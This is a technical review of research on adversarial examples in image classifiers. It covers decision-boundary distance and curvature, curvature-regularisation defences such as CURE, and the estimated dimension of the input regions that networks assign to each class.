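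The average distance grew smoothly with the dimension of the subspace, mostly over the first few dimensions. The ratio was consistently lower in the robust network, so its boundary lies at a more even distance from the image. Some two-dimensional cross-sections of the standard network are exceptions, with the boundary extending much farther out between two axes.

These averages leave out many directions. The group reported a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image, with all pixel values between 0 and 1. At worst, 40% of the sampled directions in the standard network and 60% in the robust one met this condition. The boundary is therefore close to the image in a large part of each subspace, but not in every direction. The omission probably doesn't explain the robust network's lower ratio, since more directions were left out for the standard network, and in those the boundary was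 too far away to count.

Sampling error is small by comparison. For one image, ten draws of 100 directions each from the 50-dimensional subspace gave a mean distance of 0.0933, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 between draws.

Architecture affected the distances much less than the training method did. The two standard networks had almost the same distances. Of the two robust networks, the WideResNet had the larger distances, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest.

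The dataset made more difference. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. Within a length of 2, the standard MNIST network misclassified 98% of images in the first direction, 51% in the third and 5% in the tenth. For CIFAR-10, within a length of 0.25, the figures were 98%, 94% and 89%. Paiton and colleagues suggest that optimisation was harder on MNIST because most of its pixels are already close to black or white, which leaves little room to change them. The finding that there are dozens of directions in which the boundary is almost equally close therefore applies to CIFAR-10 and may not hold for image classifiers in general.

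### Which classes lie nearby

Each of the 50 perturbations leads to some wrong class. To find out how varied these classes are, Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of their distribution for each true class:

entropy = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of perturbations that lead to class j. The entropy is zero if they all lead to one class. It is highest if they are spread evenly over all nine, when it is about 2.2 with natural logarithms.

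In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the average entropy over the ten classes from 1.52 to 1.70. The entropy rose for eight classes, with the largest increases for deer (1.41 to 1.98) and cat (1.56 to 1.97). It fell for bird (1.72 to 1.59) and ship (1.74 to 1.39).

The evidence for a general effect is weak. If the entropy were equally likely to rise or fall in each class, it would rise in at least eight of ten classes about 5% of the time, and each class had only ten images. In the WideResNet, the entropy rose for only six classes, and the average went from 1.59 to 1.66. For cats it fell from 1.53 to 1.41, whereas it rose in the ResNet.

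Distance may account for some of the increase, because the robust network's 50 perturbations are several times longer and so may reach more classes. Counting the classes within the same distance of the image in both networks would remove this difference, but the count would then cover many more directions in the standard network.

Paiton and colleagues infer that, after adversarial training, the classes near an image are less related in meaning to the image's own class. Entropy can't show this, because it measures only how evenly the perturbations are spread across classes, not which classes they lead to. If half the perturbations of a cat image lead to dog and half to deer, the entropy is the same as if half lead to truck and half to ship. Entropy would also rise if a cat image that had been close only to trucks became close to dogs, deer and horses, which are more similar to cats. Testing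 the claim would require a measure of similarity between classes, such as how often people confuse them.

The group observed that the robust network seemed to need more meaningful changes to an image before misclassifying it. When it mistook ships for cars, for example, the perturbations had added shapes like wheels. A robust network may thus have a wider mix of neighbouring classes but require changes that look more like those classes.

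### Isolated pockets and sharp protrusions

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability. They compared the examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number drawn at random is almost never rational. This would explain how a network can classify test images accurately and still misclassify an input very close to each one.

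*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) found evidence against this idea. It varied the size of a perturbation along the fast gradient sign method's direction and found that misclassified images occurred in continuous stretches, "not in fine pockets". But it tested only one direction per image.

Tramèr and colleagues then tried to count the directions. They used the fact that perturbations of L2 length ε can reach a flat boundary at distance m along up to (ε/m)² orthogonal directions, each at an angle to the shortest path. If ε is three times m, there are up to nine. In a fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 such directions within a length of 5. Random perturbations of that length in the subspace these directions spanned fooled the network 99% of the time. In a convolutional network, the average was 15 directions.

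Paiton and colleagues object that these directions weren't orthogonal. Some perturbations pushed pixel values outside the valid range, and the earlier method clipped those values afterwards, which changes a vector's direction. When they repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still orthogonal. Their own method avoids the problem by enforcing the pixel limits during the search.

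With that correction, the CIFAR-10 results are strong evidence that the errors do not lie in isolated pockets. If they did, random directions between the 50 axes would rarely lead to a boundary at a similar distance, and the distances would not grow smoothly with dimension.

The results also count against the hypothesis that the boundary has sharp protrusions. Paiton and colleagues attribute this hypothesis to *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019), but that paper instead says that natural images lie close to "low-density misclassified regions", which a gradient search finds in a few steps and random noise almost never finds. Yu and colleagues used this contrast to build a detector. It rejects an image if noise changes the network's output too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label.

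A region can extend in 50 directions and still have low density in this sense. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studied attacks that may change only some randomly chosen input values. For L2 attacks, success depends on the budget multiplied by the square root of the share of dimensions available. An attack on 50 random values out of 3,072 would therefore need about eight times the budget of an attack on the whole image. The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues found by search are exceptional, and their results are compatible with what Yu and colleagues proposed.

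### Tilted boundaries and low-dimensional data

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue that a boundary can separate the classes perfectly and still lie close to the data if it is tilted along a direction in which natural images hardly vary.

For example, suppose the inputs have two coordinates, with one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The line x₁ + t·x₂ = 0 separates them for any t, since the second coordinate is zero in both classes. Its distance from each class is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 1 for t = 0 and about 0.1 for t = 10. Training accuracy is the same for both lines, so it gives no reason to prefer the one farther from the data.

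The second explanation, from Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, is that low-dimensional data leave an attacker many directions to exploit. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that this leads to small adversarial perturbations in the simple case where all the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Each update to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in that subspace too. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial values, which an attacker can exploit.

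An attacker can exploit directions that the data doesn't use, but these directions don't make a network vulnerable by themselves. In the same paper's experiments, smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights moved the boundary much farther away in the directions orthogonal to the data. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave the images 51 times as many dimensions, and found that a linear classifier became no easier to fool.

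A third account, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), also proposes that the boundary runs close to the natural images, with shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side. The paper illustrates this with a network trained on two classes arranged in a chessboard pattern on a sheet in three-dimensional space, and maps the height of the boundary above and below the sheet.

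All three accounts predict that the boundary lies close to natural images, as Paiton and colleagues found. Their search also found ten orthogonal directions in which the distance to the boundary is similar. A single flat boundary couldn't produce this result, so it rules out the simplest version of tilting, but only that version. Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics for linear classifiers but did not claim that the boundaries of deep networks are flat.

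If these accounts are right, adversarial training should turn the boundary away from the directions in which images hardly vary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that it does, which would explain why attacks on robust networks produce more natural-looking changes. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* tested the reverse by forcing a network's gradients to line up with a few of the main directions of variation in the data, and robustness to gradient-based attacks improved.

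*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* argues that a robust classifier needs some of the low-variance directions when the main directions of variation don't fully separate the classes. It has to learn subtle features in those low-variance directions, which gradient descent does slowly, so a network that stops training too early remains vulnerable. On this view, making the classifier insensitive to all low-variance directions would be a mistake.

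Paiton and colleagues did not compare the 50 directions with the directions in which natural images vary, so their measurements can't distinguish between these views. A direct test would be to calculate how much CIFAR-10 images vary along each perturbation, in both standard and robust networks.

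## Curvature of the decision boundary

The distance to the decision boundary measures how far an image is from the boundary's nearest point. Curvature describes how the boundary bends at that point, and so how the distance to the boundary changes as an attacker turns away from the shortest path.

### From a circle to the shape operator

At each point of a smooth curve, one circle matches the curve's position, direction and rate of turning. If the circle's radius is R, the curve's curvature at that point is 1/R, as Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. A sharp bend fits a small circle, so its curvature is high, while a straight line has zero curvature.

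The boundary between an image's class i and a rival class j is the level set Fᵢⱼ = 0. We write F for Fᵢⱼ, which is positive on the image's side. At a boundary point z, the gradient ∇F is perpendicular to the boundary. Dividing it by its length gives the unit normal n, which points toward the image's side. The directions perpendicular to n form the tangent space, which has 3,071 dimensions for CIFAR-10.

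Choose a unit vector v in the tangent space and cut the boundary with the plane that contains n and v. The cut is a curve, and its curvature is the normal curvature of the boundary in direction v. To calculate it, move a small distance t from z along v, then a distance a along n to get back to the boundary. With H as the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives,

F(z + tv + an) ≈ a‖∇F‖ + ½t² vᵀHv

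This is zero when a = −t² vᵀHv / (2‖∇F‖). A circle of radius R rises from its tangent line by about t²/(2R), so the normal curvature is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

In this sign convention, which Paiton and colleagues also use, positive curvature means the boundary bends towards the image and begins to wrap around it, while negative curvature means it bends away.

The shape operator combines the curvatures in all tangent directions into one matrix:

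S = −PHP / ‖∇F‖, with P = I − nnᵀ

P removes the part of a vector that lies along the normal. The eigenvectors of S in the tangent space are the principal directions, and their eigenvalues are the principal curvatures. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest normal curvature, the next is the greatest among directions perpendicular to the first principal direction, and so on. The mean curvature is the average of the principal curvatures.

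A spherical boundary of radius r centered on the image is a simple check of the formula. With x measured from the center, F(x) = r² − ‖x‖², so the gradient at the boundary has length 2r, H = −2I, and κ(v) = 2/(2r) = 1/r in every direction. If the rival class fills the sphere and the image lies outside it, F changes sign and every principal curvature is −1/r.

When the decision boundary curves around an image (positive curvature), an attacker can reach it even by moving at right angles to the shortest path. Suppose the nearest boundary point is 0.1 from the image, and the boundary there is part of a circle of radius 0.2 that encloses the image. The attacker then reaches the boundary after moving √(0.2² − 0.1²), or about 0.17, at right angles. If the boundary were flat, the attacker would never reach it in that direction. Positive curvature can therefore explain why the boundary is almost equally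 close in several orthogonal directions, although boundaries with different rival classes can have the same effect.

Paiton and colleagues measure curvature within a subspace by putting an orthonormal basis of the subspace in the rows of a matrix Q and taking the eigenvalues of QSQᵀ. These values lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of S. The choice of subspace matters because the curvature in a random direction is an average over many principal directions. If 30 of the 3,071 principal curvatures were 1 and the rest were zero, the curvature in a random direction would average only about 0.01.

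### Errors in earlier curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues report that earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres with 2, 5 or 10 dimensions and radii from 0.1 to 10. For the 10-dimensional sphere with a radius of 1, where every curvature should be 1, the average error was 0.1 for the formula from Poole and colleagues and about 150 for a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis.

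The error in Poole and colleagues' formula is harmless. The formula matches the one for S given above except for its sign. The matrix has one row for each input dimension, but the tangent space has one dimension fewer, so the eigenvalue for the normal direction is always zero. The other eigenvalues are correct. Paiton and colleagues counted the zero as a wrong curvature, which in d dimensions adds 1/(d·r) to the average error. This is exactly the error they list for all nine spheres.

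The thesis formula has a more serious fault. It defines P as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ without first scaling the gradient to length 1, so P multiplies the normal component by 1 − ‖∇F‖², which can be very large in magnitude, instead of removing it. On a sphere, this affects only the eigenvalue in the normal direction, but a network's Hessian usually mixes normal and tangent directions, so the other eigenvalues can be wrong too. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) prints the same projection, although its code may have scaled the gradient correctly.

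Paiton and colleagues instead describe the boundary near z as the graph of a height function over all but one of the input coordinates, and derive the curvature from that function. This method is valid and gave almost exactly the right result in the sphere test. But their printed expression for the height function's second derivatives is also wrong, because its value changes when the two coordinates are swapped. The affected terms are zero for a sphere, so the sphere test can't reveal the error. Rotating the axes so that the last one points along the gradient also makes these terms zero. Paiton and colleagues suggest a change of axes for numerical stability, so their measured curvatures may still be correct.

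### ReLU boundaries are made of flat pieces

The formula for S needs second derivatives. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) note in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that a ReLU network's decision boundary is piecewise flat, so its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. The boundary can still change direction substantially across many small creases, just as a regular polygon with 100 sides has only straight edges and corners but looks like a circle from a distance.

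One solution is to measure the bending over a finite distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) do this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, using the difference between two gradients of the loss ℓ:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

H is the Hessian of the loss, z is a direction and h is the step length. To measure the curvature of a boundary, the same method uses the gradient of F. The result describes the overall bend if the step spans many cells, but the measured curvature of F is zero if the step stays within one cell. Curvatures measured this way are therefore comparable only at similar step lengths.

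Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with ELU, an activation function that is exponential for negative inputs. They report that this had little effect on clean accuracy or accuracy under attack. They therefore give curvature results only for smooth variants of the usual ReLU networks and leave networks with non-smooth activations to future work.

### Most directions are nearly flat

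Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small convolutional networks, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and a few were strongly positive or negative. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 and uses the many flat directions to explain why random noise rarely fools a network. High dimension also helps explain this, since a random direction is nearly parallel to a flat boundary and noise must therefore be large to cross it.

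The strongly curved directions were largely the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these shared directions and calculated the fraction of a perturbation's length that lay in their span. For random perturbations the fraction was 0.25, as expected by chance. For adversarial perturbations it was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in the other. For the difference between two natural images, it was about 0.1.

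Jetley and colleagues found that the curved directions also carry information about class. Moving images far enough along a direction of positive curvature pushed many of them into the class associated with that direction. They argue that networks use these same directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing them would reduce accuracy as well as vulnerability.

### Adversarial training flattens the boundary

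Paiton and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and ten adversarial directions for each. They measured curvature at boundary points between an image and one of its adversarial examples, and at boundary points between two test images.

Mean curvature was larger in magnitude at boundary points near adversarial examples than at boundary points between test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary at both sets of points, but more so near adversarial examples. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so neither network's boundary simply wrapped around the image or bulged towards it.

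Curvature was also notably larger in the subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random subspaces. The standard and robust networks differed less in random subspaces, as expected if both have boundaries that are nearly flat in most directions. A smaller test with two WideResNets, using ten images and eight directions, gave largely the same results.

Part of the flattening may follow from the greater distance between the image and the boundary. Curvature is measured per unit of length, so if training only enlarged the whole boundary around an image eightfold, matching the measured increase in distance, every curvature would fall to one eighth. The boundary would still bend just as much over the distance an attack has to travel. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary would show whether the boundary's shape had also changed, but Paiton and colleagues compare only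 the curvatures.

In the standard network, mean curvature near the images tended to be negative, both in the full input space and in the adversarial subspaces. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues reported a bias towards negative curvature. Their formula has no minus sign, so the two findings agree only if Fawzi and colleagues subtracted the score of the image's own class from the rival class's score.

The choice of boundary points could produce some of this bias. At the point nearest to an image, positive curvature can't exceed 1 divided by the distance, because a tighter bend would bring another part of the boundary closer. At a distance of 0.11, the limit is about 9. Negative curvature has no such limit, so an average over nearest points can be negative even if the boundary as a whole bends equally in both directions.

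### Penalising the curvature of the loss

If adversarial training makes networks robust by reducing curvature, then reducing curvature directly should also make them robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with curvature regularisation (CURE), which reduces the curvature of the loss as a function of the input rather than the curvature of the boundary.

They first found that fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples sharply lowered the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. They then worked out how these eigenvalues affect robustness. Suppose an image becomes misclassified when its loss rises by c. If the loss has slope g and curvature ν in the direction of attack, it rises by gt + ½νt² over a distance t, and reaches c at

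t = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

For many dimensions, this is a lower bound on the distance if g is the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue, assuming that the quadratic approximation holds. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction. Some values for c = 1 show how slope and curvature each matter:

| Slope g | Curvature ν | Distance to misclassification |
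|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 |

CURE adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

ℓ(x) + γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The direction z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1. The group chose it because the loss tends to curve most strongly along its gradient. The penalty, weighted by γ, is small if the gradient hardly changes over the step. They fine-tuned standard networks with the penalty for 20 epochs. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, whereas a strong attack for adversarial training takes about ten.

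The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured against 20-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The adversarial training figures come from Madry and colleagues.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.6% | 0.0% |
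| WideResNet-28-10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples. Its penalty measures curvature along only one direction per image, but total curvature, estimated from random directions, also fell. Robust accuracy rose as curvature fell during fine-tuning.

### Stronger attacks and later methods

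A defence can appear robust because it makes gradients useless to an attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this with two attacks. PGD with 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients was less successful than PGD.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, later lowered the figures for CURE to 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost a similar amount, three percentage points, while 13 of the 49 networks evaluated lost more than ten. Most of CURE's robustness was therefore real, but it remained less robust than adversarial training.

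Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, retrained the methods on a WideResNet-28-8 with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Under their strongest attack, CURE reached 45.43% accuracy, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training and 49.48% for TRADES. Much of CURE's improvement over its original results came from a different learning rate schedule, so those results had understated how well the method could perform.

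Their own penalty reached 51.13%. It searches the whole perturbation budget for the δ at which a linear prediction of the loss is most wrong:

max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A second term penalises the change in loss that the gradient predicts at this δ. The method thus controls both slope and bending over the whole region an attacker can reach, whereas CURE checks a single short step. A larger network trained this way reached 52.81%, and 52.84% under AutoAttack. Today's most robust network was trained with TRADES, so a curvature penalty isn't needed for the best results.

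Qin and colleagues also found that adversarial training doesn't always make the loss more linear. The largest error of the linear prediction was around 10 when they trained with only one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. When the training attack is weak, the network can learn a loss surface that curves so that following the gradient misses adversarial examples that still exist nearby.

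Several later methods use low curvature to aid adversarial training or guarantee robustness. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the same linear prediction error to stop low-compute adversarial training from suddenly failing. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robustness on test data from falling late in training. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a network's curvature from its layers, uses that limit to certify a radius within which no attack can succeed, and penalises it during training.

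### A curved loss with a flat boundary

The loss can be strongly curved even if the boundary is perfectly flat. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−F)). If p is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, and H is again the Hessian of F, the Hessian of the loss is

p(1 − p) ∇F∇Fᵀ − pH

The first term depends only on the gradient and curves the loss along the normal to the boundary. The second term contains the boundary's curvature. Along a unit tangent vector v, the first term is zero, so the curvature of the loss is p‖∇F‖κ(v).

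A linear classifier has H = 0 and a flat boundary, but its loss has a curvature of ¼‖∇F‖² at the boundary, where p is one half. Reducing the gradient's length from 20 to 1, as in the invented comparison of a standard and a robust network, would reduce this curvature from 100 to 0.25 while the boundary stayed flat. So a large fall in the curvature of the loss doesn't prove that the boundary has become flatter.

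Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' measurements suggest that both terms matter. They calculated the absolute cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction of the loss, which would be 1 if only the first term were present. It rose from 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning to 0.90 afterwards, consistent with the second term shrinking relative to the first. Their cross-sections also show flatter boundaries after fine-tuning, but they report numerical curvatures only for the loss.

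### A flat boundary can lie close to the data

Curvature does not measure the boundary's position. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are flat but still pass very close to the data. They have no curvature to remove, so only turning them would make the classifier more robust.

Flat boundaries can allow one perturbation to fool a classifier on most images. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) prove this for linear classifiers, though some images need the negative of the perturbation. If every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, the length needed grows only with the square root of the number of classes minus one, regardless of the number of pixels. For deep networks, this argument greatly overestimates the length needed, and they instead attribute the networks' vulnerability to directions in which the boundary has positive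 curvature for many images.

Distinguishing slope from curvature also resolves an apparent conflict about linearity. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that robust networks are more linear. A linear function with a steep slope is easy to attack, as the last row of the table of slopes and curvatures shows. But at a fixed slope, upward curvature makes the loss rise faster, so a smaller perturbation causes misclassification.

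## Size and dimension of the input region assigned to a class

Distance and curvature describe the decision boundary near particular images, not the whole region of input space that a network assigns to a class. That region contains far more than photographs. For example, a standard classifier labels many images "cat" with high confidence even though they look like pure noise to people. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that class regions extend in far too many directions, and that this causes adversarial examples.

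They define a network's perceptual manifold for class c as the set of all inputs that it confidently assigns to c:

{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c for input x, and D is the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The manifold here is a set of inputs, whereas Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky had earlier used the term for clouds of neural responses.

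A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if it assigns an image a probability of 0.95, it assigns every image close enough to that one a probability above 0.9. Any nonempty region therefore contains small balls that extend in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, the region's dimension is always 3,072, in robust and standard networks alike, so it isn't a manifold in the usual sense. The group estimates the number of directions in which a sample of images from the region spreads out appreciably.

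### Sampling the region and estimating its dimension

The sampling procedure resembles an attack without a limit on the size of the perturbation:

1. Start from a noise image, with every pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Take a small step along the gradient of ln p(c | x), which raises the probability of class c.
3. Clip any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep the resulting image.

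Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million such images per class. The search sometimes needed added noise or momentum, mostly in the more robust networks, and failed for one class in each of two networks. The group left out networks whose defences hide their gradients.

The first estimate of dimension is the participation ratio, calculated here from the covariance matrix of the sampled images. It can range from 1 to 3,072.

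The second is the two-nearest-neighbour method, which comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, find the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density of points is roughly constant out to r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball smaller by a factor of μ has μ⁻ᵈ times the volume, so

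P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ⁻ᵈ

The second neighbour is at least 10% farther away than the first for 83% of points in two dimensions, but for only 15% in twenty. Taking logarithms gives a straight line whose slope is the dimension:

−ln(1 − F(μ)) = d · ln μ

where F(μ) is the share of points with a ratio of at most μ.

The two estimates can differ even with unlimited data. For a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, Facco and colleagues obtained 2.01 with their method, because the sheet is locally two-dimensional. The participation ratio can approach 3, because it counts the straight directions in which the whole roll spreads.

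The number of points the two-nearest-neighbour method needs grows exponentially with the dimension. Facco and colleagues tested it in up to 20 dimensions and advised repeating it on smaller subsamples to find a range of sample sizes where the result stays constant. Salvatore and colleagues found no such range for the networks' regions. Their estimates were still rising with the logarithm of the sample size at a million images, so they report the estimates as lower bounds.

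### Dimension falls as robust accuracy rises

The table compares the regions with sets of natural images of the same classes. "PR" stands for the participation ratio and "2NN" for the two-nearest-neighbour estimate.

| Network | Input values | PR, natural images | 2NN, natural images | PR, network's region | 2NN, network's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 | about 3,000 | at least 500 |
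| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 24 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 10 | 21 | 2,650 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, scenes at full resolution | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured | over 130,000 | not measured |

For CIFAR-10, the group compared 18 networks from RobustBench. Both estimates of dimension, averaged over the ten classes, fell as robust accuracy rose. The paper calls this a clear negative correlation but gives no coefficient. Dogs show how steep the decline is:

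| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio of its dog region |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,000 |
| 43.21% | 1,397 |
| 60.04% | 307 |
| 71.07% | 133 |

The dimension of the input region varies widely between classes in the same network. In the network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the frog region has a participation ratio of 3,016, about the same as in the standard network. A network can therefore become much more robust while the region for at least one class keeps about the same dimension.

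On ImageNet, the participation ratio also fell with robust accuracy. That comparison covered nine classes and included only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, to reduce the effect of differences in ordinary performance.

Almost all the sampled images look like noise. The exceptions come from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. In the network with 71.07% robust accuracy, people can recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, whose regions have participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

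A region can have a lower dimension without spreading in the same directions as natural images. The group found that the main directions of variation in the two aligned at chance level for standard networks and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. Natural images also have much more power in coarse patterns than in fine detail. Samples from standard networks have equal power at all scales, and those from robust networks fall in between.

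Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't become robust unless its regions become as low-dimensional as the sets of images that people assign to each class. But none of these 18 networks was trained to have low-dimensional regions, so comparing them can't show whether low dimension causes robustness or is a side effect of the training that makes networks robust.

### In standard networks, the estimates match the starting noise

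The samples begin as noise, and the search stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify a noise image as a cat, the samples will be almost the same noise, and their measured dimension will be that of the noise.

A formula from Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, makes it possible to check this. They show that a finite sample lowers the participation ratio. When all input values are included, as they are here, their result reduces to

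1/PR measured ≈ 1/number of samples + 1/PR true

Uniform noise has a true participation ratio equal to the number of input values. A million noise images, with no network involved, should therefore have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. The figures for standard networks and full-resolution CLIP are within about 3% of these values.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimates also match. The squared distances from one noise image to a million others cluster closely around their average; for CIFAR-10, the average is 512 and the standard deviation is about 10. The two smallest distances are therefore nearly equal, and a rough calculation of their typical ratio gives a dimension estimate of about 470 for CIFAR-10 and 3,500 at full resolution. Salvatore and colleagues report at least 500 for the standard network and at least 3,450 for CLIP.

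Both estimates therefore depend on where the search starts. For example, single-colour images vary in only three directions, one for each colour channel. If a standard network needed equally small changes to assign these images to the class, a sample found by starting the search from them would have a participation ratio near 3.

Almost any noise image lies very close to one that a standard network confidently classifies as a cat. The participation ratio of about 3,000 is largely another measure of this short distance. In robust networks, the search has to move the images much farther, and they become more alike as they move, which lowers their participation ratio.

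The comparison with people has a similar weakness, because the natural images are all photographs from a dataset. The human counterpart of a network's region would be every image that people confidently call a cat, including drawings and noisy photographs. Adding independent noise to every pixel, with the same total variance as the photographs, would raise the participation ratio from 10 to about 40, yet people would still recognise many of the pictures. The gap between networks and people is probably real, because people don't see cats in noise, but these figures overstate it.

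### A toy model of distance and dimension

To explain why a higher-dimensional region should be closer to a given image, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions. Its centre c and the starting image x are both random points in the cube [0, 1]ᴰ.

Each coordinate of x − c has variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. No choice of point in the d-dimensional ellipsoid can reduce the distance along the D − d directions perpendicular to it, so these directions contribute exactly (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance.

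Along the other d directions, x lies about √(d/6) from the centre. The model replaces the ellipsoid by a ball of radius R, the root mean square of its semi-axes. If x is outside the ball, the remaining distance is √(d/6) − R, and otherwise it is zero. Together,

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

The group drew the semi-axes uniformly between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3. For CIFAR-10, the two terms are then

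| Dimension d | (D − d)/6 | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 0 | 509 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| 3,060 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

The paper gives a squared distance of about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, but the formula gives only 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a ball, which ignores the short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52.

The model supports the claim only if the regions are also large. A ball of radius 5 that spans all 3,072 dimensions is still at an expected squared distance of about 310, more than half the distance for d = 20. Strictly, every region has full dimension, so the first term is zero for all networks and only the second term, which depends on size, can differ between them.

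The size of a class's region is harder to establish than the paper's phrase "exponential misalignment" suggests. The phrase is based on the argument that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a region with 3,000 dimensions must contain exponentially more images than one with 20. But volume can also shrink exponentially with dimension, as with a cube with sides of ½, which has a volume of 2⁻³⁰⁷² in 3,072 dimensions. The ten CIFAR-10 regions can't overlap, because two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9, so on average each fills at most a tenth of input space. Thin regions can come close to every image while filling very little of that space.

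Salvatore and colleagues chose the semi-axes so that the ellipsoid's volume would roughly match their estimate for a standard network's region. An ellipsoid with these axes has more than 10²⁷⁰ times the volume of the whole cube of possible images, so the estimate can't be right. Where a class's region isn't tiny, its volume could simply be measured as the share of uniform noise images that exceed 0.9 for that class before any gradient step.

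In the real networks, the group also measured the squared distance between each noise image and the sample the search reached from it. The average was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

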